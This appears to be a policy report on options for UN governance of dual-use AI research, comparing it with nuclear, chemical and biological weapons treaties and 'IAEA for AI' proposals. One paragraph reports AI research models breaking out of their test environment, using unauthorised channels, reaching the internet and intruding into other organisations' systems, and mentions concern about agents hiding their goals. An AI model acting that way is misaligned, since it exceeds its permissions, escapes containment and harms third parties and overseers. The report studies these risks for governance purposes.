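# Can a UN body regulate AI research without losing its benefits? Options for governing dual-use machine learning

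## What is being asked, and what a UN body can do

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers find statistical patterns in data instead of following rules written by programmers. Chatbots use it, as do programs that predict the shapes of proteins or help doctors catch breast cancer earlier. Much of the research behind these systems can also be used to cause harm. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a generative model of the kind that helps chemists find new drugs to design toxic molecules instead. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) cites the experiment as a sign that AI may open new ways of inflicting harm.

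Governments, companies and scholars disagree about what to do. Some want an international body, most naturally one under the United Nations, to restrict research that could help someone build weapons or could produce systems beyond human control. But useful research often relies on the same methods, computers and people. The useful work is substantial. AI systems have predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which researchers now use in drug discovery and in the study of antibiotic resistance, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). A rule against the dangerous work may hinder some of this. How much depends on what the rule covers, at what point it applies and who has the power to make it.

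### Dual use and the stages of AI work

Research that can serve both good and harmful ends is usually called dual use. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that the technologies underlying weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. People who work on arms control and export licences still use it narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it covers anything with a good or harmless main purpose that could also be used for harm its makers did not intend. The wider definition is necessary for AI. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data and extort money. The narrow definition would not cover this case because no army took part.

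The wide definition has the opposite fault, since it covers nearly everything. Boulanin and colleagues think that many, if not most, peaceful AI applications can be turned to harmful ends, and they admit that the same is true of machetes and cars. They think AI differs because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, allows attacks on a much larger scale and might supply new means of attack. A law against "dual-use AI research" as such would be a law against almost all AI research. Because the differences they describe are matters of degree, a workable rule also needs to test how much a given model or finding adds to what an attacker could already do.

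The term "dual use" also covers only misuse, where a person uses a tool to do harm. Boulanin and colleagues treat accidents as a separate category, in which a system fails, or works as designed but has effects nobody wanted. Loss of human control over a very capable AI system belongs in this category because it could happen without a malicious user. Many AI specialists find that scenario implausible, while others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, think it increasingly likely. Misuse and accidents call for different rules. Keeping a dangerous finding unpublished, for example, does not prevent an accident with a model inside its developer's own laboratory.

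AI work passes through stages, and a rule can apply at any of them:

- **Research** produces new methods, models or findings, and includes the training of experimental models.
- **Development** turns the results into a finished model, which a company trains at full scale, tests and fits with safeguards.
- **Release** puts the model into other people's hands, either as a service that the company can withdraw or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify it.
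- **Use** is whatever people then do with it.

A state can punish harmful uses, require tests before release, demand a permit for large training runs or forbid a line of research. If it regulates use, courts can see what somebody did and leave harmless users alone, but the rule has to cover millions of people, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. If it regulates research, officials have far fewer people to watch, but they have to judge work before anyone knows what it is good for.

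Events in July 2026 made it harder to argue that rules on release and use are enough. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and it traced the incident mainly to a research model kept for internal use. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI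 Agents Advance*. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. No customer was using the research model, so a law confined to products on the market would not have covered it. The incident alone does not justify banning research, though. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN scientific panel gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and a rule on how companies contain their tests would address that. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

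### Legal forms and the source of binding power

People who call for "a UN body" may mean any of four legal forms. The simplest is an organ of the UN itself. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, and the Security Council, which has fifteen members, can each set up a subsidiary body by resolution, without a new treaty. This is quick, but the new body can have no more power than the organ that created it.

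A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), has its own founding treaty, members and budget, and an agreement that ties it to the UN. States can give such an agency some power to make rules. The WHO's assembly, for instance, can adopt regulations on the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that doesn't reject them in time.

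The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is less closely tied to the UN. It is an autonomous organisation with its own statute, but it reports to the General Assembly and can bring a state's breach before the Security Council. Finally, states can write a treaty on one subject and create a body to oversee it, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention and its organisation in The Hague. Depending on the treaty, such a body may employ hundreds of inspectors or consist of a yearly conference and a few clerks.

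Whatever form a UN body takes, its power to bind states comes from one of two sources. The usual source is consent, since a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Treaties do not normally bind companies, so if one limited the training of AI models, the United States would have to pass or use its own law before the limit applied to OpenAI.

The other source is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council determine that something threatens the peace and order measures that every member state must carry out, whether or not it agrees. In 2004 the Council used this power in Resolution 1540 to make all states adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It could legally treat some AI work the same way. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France made an argument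 pointing in this direction at the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, when it said that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. But a Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to the UN panel's figures as reported by The Next Web. Either could block a Council order, and a treaty without them would not cover most of the work it was meant to govern.

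The General Assembly has no power to regulate AI research. Its resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's budget and internal affairs. It can still create bodies, call conferences and open treaty negotiations. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Any resulting convention would bind only the states that joined it.

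### What such a body could do

Regulation is one of several jobs that people have proposed for an international AI institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the wider literature and identifies seven models, separating political forums from scientific ones and adding a body for emergencies. The table groups the main functions and shows what the UN has for each in AI as of December 2026.

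| Function | What the body does | Example from another field | At the UN, for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Gathers and weighs evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Forum | Brings governments together to compare policies and negotiate | UN climate conferences | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Standards | Writes common technical rules | International Civil Aviation Organization | ITU groups working on AI agents |
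| Inspection | Checks that parties keep to the rules | IAEA | None |
| Joint research | Runs shared projects or laboratories | CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva | None |
| Access | Spreads tools, training or products | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A capacity-building network and a fund, both at an early stage |

Only inspection and standards that states make compulsory would restrict research. Joint research and access can help keep the benefits or compensate states that accept limits. The General Assembly can set up a panel or a forum by resolution, but inspectors need a treaty or the cooperation of the state concerned to enter a company's premises.

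### The UN's AI bodies in December 2026

The UN has so far built a trimmed version of the plan proposed by its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts it convened in October 2023. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body started from the problem of uneven membership in international AI initiatives. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7 and OECD principles, and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to build capacity in poorer countries, a framework for data, and a "light, agile" AI office in the UN Secretariat. It discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

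The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by Resolution 79/325. It appointed the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to serve from February 2026 to February 2029. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting, and told the organisation not to try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Panel has no power to do either, and its *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July, describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report also finds that policymakers want solid evidence before they legislate, but that the technology has often changed by the time they have it. This finding applies directly to any plan to restrict research. The Panel can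 also respond to events, as it did in September with its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion.

The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, as Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. That is less often than the Advisory Body had wanted. But 111 of the countries in Geneva had taken no part in earlier talks on the subject, according to UA.News in *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched the Dialogue in September 2025, he named safe systems, effective oversight and "open innovation", with open-source tools available to all, among its aims, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. These aims can conflict, since a limit on open-weight models would serve safety and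 oversight at the expense of open innovation.

Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", Arab News reported. The framework would cover common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. It is hard to tell how firm this request was, because he asked states only to "begin discussions" when he spoke to reporters at the close of the summit, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The summit had no treaty or binding rules on its agenda. Mediafax, in *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, described its purpose as finding common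 principles and methods that states could fit to their own systems.

Even modest texts now divide the membership. Within days of the summit, a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and support the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes reported a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). (The Russian news site 72news.ru gave 42 abstentions in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).) Brazil, China and India voted in favour; the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected. Some of the opposition concerned procedure, so the 57 votes should not all be read as votes against a UN role. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly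 procedural, and the EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before states had discussed the substance.

The full Assembly takes up the draft in December and has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for the 15th. According to Biometric Update, the plenary should build political support for the Dialogue in May. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he asked for.

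## How the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties treat research

Nuclear physics, microbiology and chemistry have all produced research that can be used to save lives or to kill, and states wrote a treaty for each field: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. All three restrict weapons and leave most research alone. The first plan for nuclear research, which the United States proposed in 1946, was much stricter. It would have transferred part of that research from national governments to an international body.

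### An international monopoly on dangerous research

A panel advising Dean Acheson's State Department committee worked out the idea. David Lilienthal, a US official who had run public power projects, led the panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) dismissed a bare promise to renounce atomic weapons and was almost as critical of inspecting plants that each country owned. The same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended.

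The panel proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and that it alone run the mines, refineries and plants that make bomb material. Anyone else's operation would be illegal whatever its motive, so an inspector who found another uranium mine would not have to determine its purpose. The panel conceded that a country might hide one illegal site, but argued that it could hardly hide the whole chain of work from the mine to the bomb.

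The plan divided research the same way. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the reason: a new discovery might make some other material dangerous, and the Authority had to be the first to know so that it could revise the division. All other research would stay with universities, companies and governments. A laboratory that wanted a small reactor would submit its design, obtain a licence and lease "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a weapon. The panel expected light inspection to be enough, since even a dozen such reactors in one country would produce too little material for a bomb. In its covering letter, printed in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee praised the plan for "leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research".

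Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority's monopoly on explosives research and placed other atomic research under "reasonable licensing arrangements". Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and safe work was "not hard and fast" and would have to move with new discoveries. His main addition was a set of penalties, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, for states that built a bomb or ran a dangerous project without a licence. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working.

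The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. In *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*, a US diplomatic telegram of the same month, Smith reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had counter-proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union then opposed it in the Security Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might lock in the American lead, even briefly. The plan failed because the two sides disagreed about who would disarm first and who could escape punishment, so nobody learned whether an international body could separate dangerous research from other research.

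### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953 with a more modest proposal than Baruch's, and the IAEA, which opened in 1957, was more modest still. It has no monopoly, and it counts material that belongs to others rather than owning the dangerous material itself, as Baruch's Authority would have done. Its statute gives it two jobs: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, partly by encouraging research and training scientists, and to make sure that its help does not serve a military purpose.

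Most of that counting follows from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes. The treaty sets different duties for two groups of states. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them, and in Article III it accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

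In return, Article IV confirms these states' "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information, with special regard for poorer countries. In Article VI, the five also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article III requires the IAEA to inspect without hampering economic or technological development. A nearly identical clause later appeared in the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

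The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions research only as a right. Article II bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons but does not define when designing a weapon becomes manufacturing one. In 1968, while the Senate was considering the treaty, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, said that building a prototype bomb would count as manufacture, as would making parts with no conceivable use outside a nuclear weapon. He added that evidence of a purpose to acquire a weapon would tend to show a breach. On his reading, the same calculation about neutrons could be lawful in one country and evidence of a violation in another, depending on the country's purpose. The treaty does not limit the five nuclear-weapon states' own weapons research. Any party can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

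### How the IAEA checks

IAEA safeguards start when a state declares a new nuclear facility to the agency, which it does as soon as it decides to build one. The state then supplies the plant's layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, and the route the material will take through the building. Inspectors use this information to choose where to measure.

The operator then records everything that enters, leaves or gets lost, and the state passes reports on to the IAEA. At the end of a set period, inspectors check whether the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals the stock they find. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the two figures never match exactly because no measurement is perfect, so inspectors have to decide whether a gap is an ordinary error or a sign of theft.

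Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. On site, inspectors count fuel assemblies, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare the results with the books. They must allow for the possibility that the operator is cheating. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. An operator can also take material all at once or in small amounts over many months, and inspectors need different checks for each.

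Two figures determine how hard the IAEA looks. One is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, with an allowance for losses along the way. The other is the detection time, meaning the time inspectors have to notice that material has gone. An IAEA text quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that this should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work. The glossary gives these values:

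| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Metal of highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Money and politics, as well as physics, help keep these numbers where they are. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because the two make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically short of funds. A state might therefore divert enough plutonium for a weapon while staying below the IAEA's threshold. The threshold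 is still useful because everyone knows in advance what the inspectors have to find.

### Research that states have to report

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards track nuclear material, so they barely cover research that uses none. A team can improve a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, without having any uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. This led to a long review of safeguards, which *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces draft by draft. In May 1997, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, whose main aim is to give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

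The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to report research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle covers the steps from processing uranium to dealing with used fuel. For projects that the government funds, authorises or controls, at home or abroad, the state gives a general description and the location. It sends the first report within 180 days and an update by 15 May each year. It also describes its approved plans for the next ten years, including research. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the work, and only if it concerns enrichment, the reprocessing of used fuel or the treatment of certain highly radioactive waste.

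The weaker rule for private work came out of a disagreement between governments. Germany argued that many firms and institutes planned and funded nuclear research without a licence, and that the government often had no legal means of making them provide information. Japan and Canada raised similar difficulties, while Egypt and Slovakia wanted no reporting of private research. Most speakers, including the United States, opposed a weaker duty for private work. Some governments also asked to make their reports subject to national law, but the IAEA's staff replied that a state could then pass laws to avoid its obligations under the protocol. The chairman settled on the phrase "every reasonable effort". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Mexico called the phrase a loophole, while Britain insisted that it was a serious obligation.

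The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with work on medical, agricultural and environmental uses. The IAEA receives information about the research the protocol does cover, and inspectors may visit a declared research site to resolve a question about what the state has reported, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. They can look around, take samples, measure radiation and read production and shipping records. The state can ask for "managed access", which lets it shield trade secrets or knowledge that would help others build weapons, provided that the inspectors can still do their job. If the state cannot let them in, it has to satisfy them by other means.

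Scientists never need the IAEA's permission to do research. The protocol makes their research visible so that inspectors can compare it with everything else they know about a country. A centrifuge project in a state that has no use for enriched uranium would lead inspectors to ask questions, but it would not be illegal for that reason alone.

The additional protocol binds only states that sign one. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 also had an additional protocol, according to the IAEA. The nuclear-weapon states accept much narrower versions. Britain's protocol, published by the UK government, requires it to report only research that is done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. Even a full protocol does not guarantee that inspectors can reach a conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material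 was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: purposes and quantities

Chemists could not have copied this approach directly, because chemical weapons have no counterpart to plutonium. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was a weapon in the First World War. Phosgene killed far more soldiers in that war than chlorine did, and manufacturers use it to make plastics. A ban on every substance that can poison people would close much of the chemical industry.

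The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include research, industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the word "develop" covers research only if its aim is a weapon. The criterion also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet invented, so states do not have to amend the treaty for each new one.

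A purpose is hard to inspect, though, so the convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states have to declare and where inspectors go. The ban itself still depends on purpose, so a chemical on none of the lists is a weapon if somebody means to poison people with it.

Schedule 1 contains agents with little use outside warfare, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne of them in total. It may make them at a single small facility, with a few exceptions that the convention sets out by weight:

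- A laboratory that makes **less than 100 grams a year** for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes has nothing to declare and receives no inspectors.
- A laboratory that makes **between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year** for those purposes needs its government's approval, and the state has to declare it and open it to inspection.
- One further facility may make **up to 10 kilograms a year** for protective purposes, such as tests of gas masks, on the same conditions.

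This is the nearest that any of the three treaties comes to licensing research. The national government issues the permit, and whether a laboratory needs one depends on the mass of poison involved, regardless of how novel or alarming the scientific question is. The exemption for small amounts also shows that the drafters had armies in mind rather than terrorists, since a hundred grams of nerve agent is useless to an army but could kill a great many people in a terrorist attack.

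The other two schedules cover chemicals with larger civilian uses, so their thresholds are higher. A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, such as phosgene or hydrogen cyanide. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants to check that production matches the declarations. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. No state requested one in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, although several accused others of breaches.

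In return, Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention promises that the treaty will not hamper economic or technological development, and gives parties the right to exchange chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes. Article X provides for help to a state that suffers a chemical attack. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western exporters, still coordinates export controls on chemicals and equipment that could serve a weapons programme. Iran and other developing countries have long argued that this breaks Article XI. The exporters reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they use licence checks to avoid doing so.

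### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is two decades older than its chemical counterpart and much shorter. In Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. The test is again purpose, but the convention lists no agents and sets no permitted quantities. It does not forbid research. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the text opened for signature in 1972 dropped that ban.

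Quantity limits would have helped less with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. Unlike uranium, bacteria multiply, and a vial can become a large stock in days, so an inspector who finds only a vial has learned little. It is also hard to infer intent from equipment, since vaccine makers and weapons programmes both need live germs and fermentation tanks. Even the work can be the same, because testing an anthrax vaccine requires growing anthrax.

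Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties the usual right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and includes a promise not to hamper development. The convention has no means of checking compliance. A party that suspects another can consult it under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Since 1987 parties have also exchanged yearly reports, which now cover their high-security laboratories and their research on protection against biological attack. These reports resemble the research declarations under the Additional Protocol, but no inspector follows them up. In the early 2020s only about half of the parties submitted one.

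From 1995, states tried to fix this by negotiating a protocol with its own inspection organisation. In the spring of 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete text. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

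The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Drug companies had warned for years about the risk to business information. A firm may have spent heavily on one strain of microbe or one production process, and a swab taken by an inspector could reveal it. The security concern was that declarations about biodefence laboratories, and visits to them, would let an enemy learn which germs a country could and could not protect itself against.

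Biodefence also showed that a rule based on purpose is weak when outsiders cannot inspect the work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from equipment on open sale and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that they planned to engineer a stronger strain of anthrax. Officials said this was all defensive, to find out what an attacker might do. The convention permits protective work, so the agencies may have complied with it, but any other country could make the same claim about the same projects.

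Many American allies had wanted to continue, since they thought modest checks were better than none. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed. Mahley had a strong point that a visit of a few days to a modern laboratory might well miss a hidden programme. The argument about business secrets is harder to accept in full, because American chemical companies had backed the chemical convention, with its inspections and confidentiality rules. But a strain of microbe is easier to steal than a chemical plant, and drug companies had more to lose.

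Governments have made limited progress since then. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The United States had blocked the protocol, but in September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In late November 2026 the convention still had no inspectors. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the convention faces "a defining test" of whether it can match the pace of biology. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures need to cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel, as well as more familiar threats.

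Russia has proposed the most extensive controls. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wants a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with effective verification, and a system under the convention to assess new biology and control the relevant research, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. None of the three treaties provides for international control of research. Lavrov made the proposal while accusing unnamed states of military biological work abroad, so it is poor evidence that agreement is near. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries also asked the UN Secretary-General to review the rules under which he can investigate the reported use of chemical or biological weapons. Those rules have not changed in substance since 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). They apply only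 after a reported attack, so they do not cover research in laboratories unconnected to one.

### What the three have in common

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What it forbids** | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five parties | Developing, making, holding or using toxic chemicals as weapons | Developing, making or holding germs and toxins without a peaceful justification |
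| **What research it leaves free** | All peaceful research; states with an additional protocol report some fuel-cycle work | All research for permitted purposes; laboratories need approval to make 100 g or more a year of the worst agents | All research, as long as it is not the development of a weapon |
| **How it checks** | IAEA accounts, seals, cameras and inspections | Declarations and OPCW inspections; challenge inspections on request | Yearly reports that nobody verifies; complaints to the Security Council |
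| **What it offers in return** | A right to peaceful nuclear technology; a promise to negotiate on disarmament | Free exchange for permitted purposes; help after an attack | Free exchange for peaceful purposes |

The officials who apply these treaties deal mainly with materials, quantities and purposes, and very little with ideas. Even the research declarations required by the Additional Protocol do not cover basic science. Baruch's plan would have closed a whole subject to everyone outside one institution, but it never took effect. The treaties mostly leave ideas alone partly because inspectors cannot measure what people know the way they can weigh material. Politics also mattered, because most countries wanted the science and each treaty offered them a right to it.

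Urbina's experiment with toxic molecules falls into this gap. His team made no chemicals, so no threshold applied and they had nothing to declare. Their purpose was also lawful, because they were trying to warn people. If a government had run the same program to build a weapon, it would have broken the chemical convention from the first day, but inspectors would have had no reason to visit.

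## The case for an agency that inspects AI developers and can forbid training runs

Urbina's team produced no physical material for an inspector to measure, but training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, a large building to hold them and as much electricity as a town uses. People who want an "IAEA for AI" think inspectors could monitor these much as they monitor uranium.

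### Who wants an "IAEA for AI"

The idea became popular in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an agency like the IAEA eventually. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, it would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. Smaller projects would need no licence. In June, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, though only member states could create one. Later that month, Afina and Lewis (2023), writing for the London research institute Chatham House, argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the IAEA was the wrong model.

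Altman returned to the idea in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he wanted the new body to coordinate risk assessment and make the development of powerful systems more transparent. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led organisation with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report, listed its main tasks as setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks, and developing common policies on risky deployments. The list did not include inspections or a power to stop training. On these accounts, OpenAI was asking for less in 2026 than its founders had in 2023, although its models had become far more capable.

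In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026) point out that Altman did not mention the UN when he called in the *Financial Times* in July for a forum led by the United States. Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the UN's advisory body, which stopped short of recommending an agency in 2024. They now want one because AI moves faster than legislation, national rules are drifting apart, companies resist outside scrutiny, and most countries have no say over technology that will change their schools and hospitals. Their agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that lack experts. It would not "license every model". A coalition of willing states could start it, so that neither the United States nor China could delay it at the outset.

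In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison leaves much open, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states unequally and does not restrict peaceful research.

Most of these proposals are a few paragraphs long, so finding out how an inspecting agency would affect research requires looking at a complete design.

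### Why inspectors would come before the model exists

Testing a model only when a company wants to release it may be too late, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then a thief may have copied it, or it may already have caused harm. The Hugging Face intrusion supports Belfield's point, since OpenAI traced it mainly to a research model that it had never released. Afina and Lewis, however, prefer something like testing before release, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches and thorough audits.

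Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, therefore wants regulators to step in before training begins. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can estimate its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and Belfield assumes this will continue. He would apply the strictest rules to training runs above a fixed compute threshold. He admits his plan would make much less sense if developers found ways to build powerful models with far less compute.

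National regulators could do this alone, but each government would worry that its neighbours were using laxer rules to attract companies, and that a dangerous model trained abroad could do damage at home. Belfield thinks governments will want an outside body to confirm that others are keeping to the same standard.

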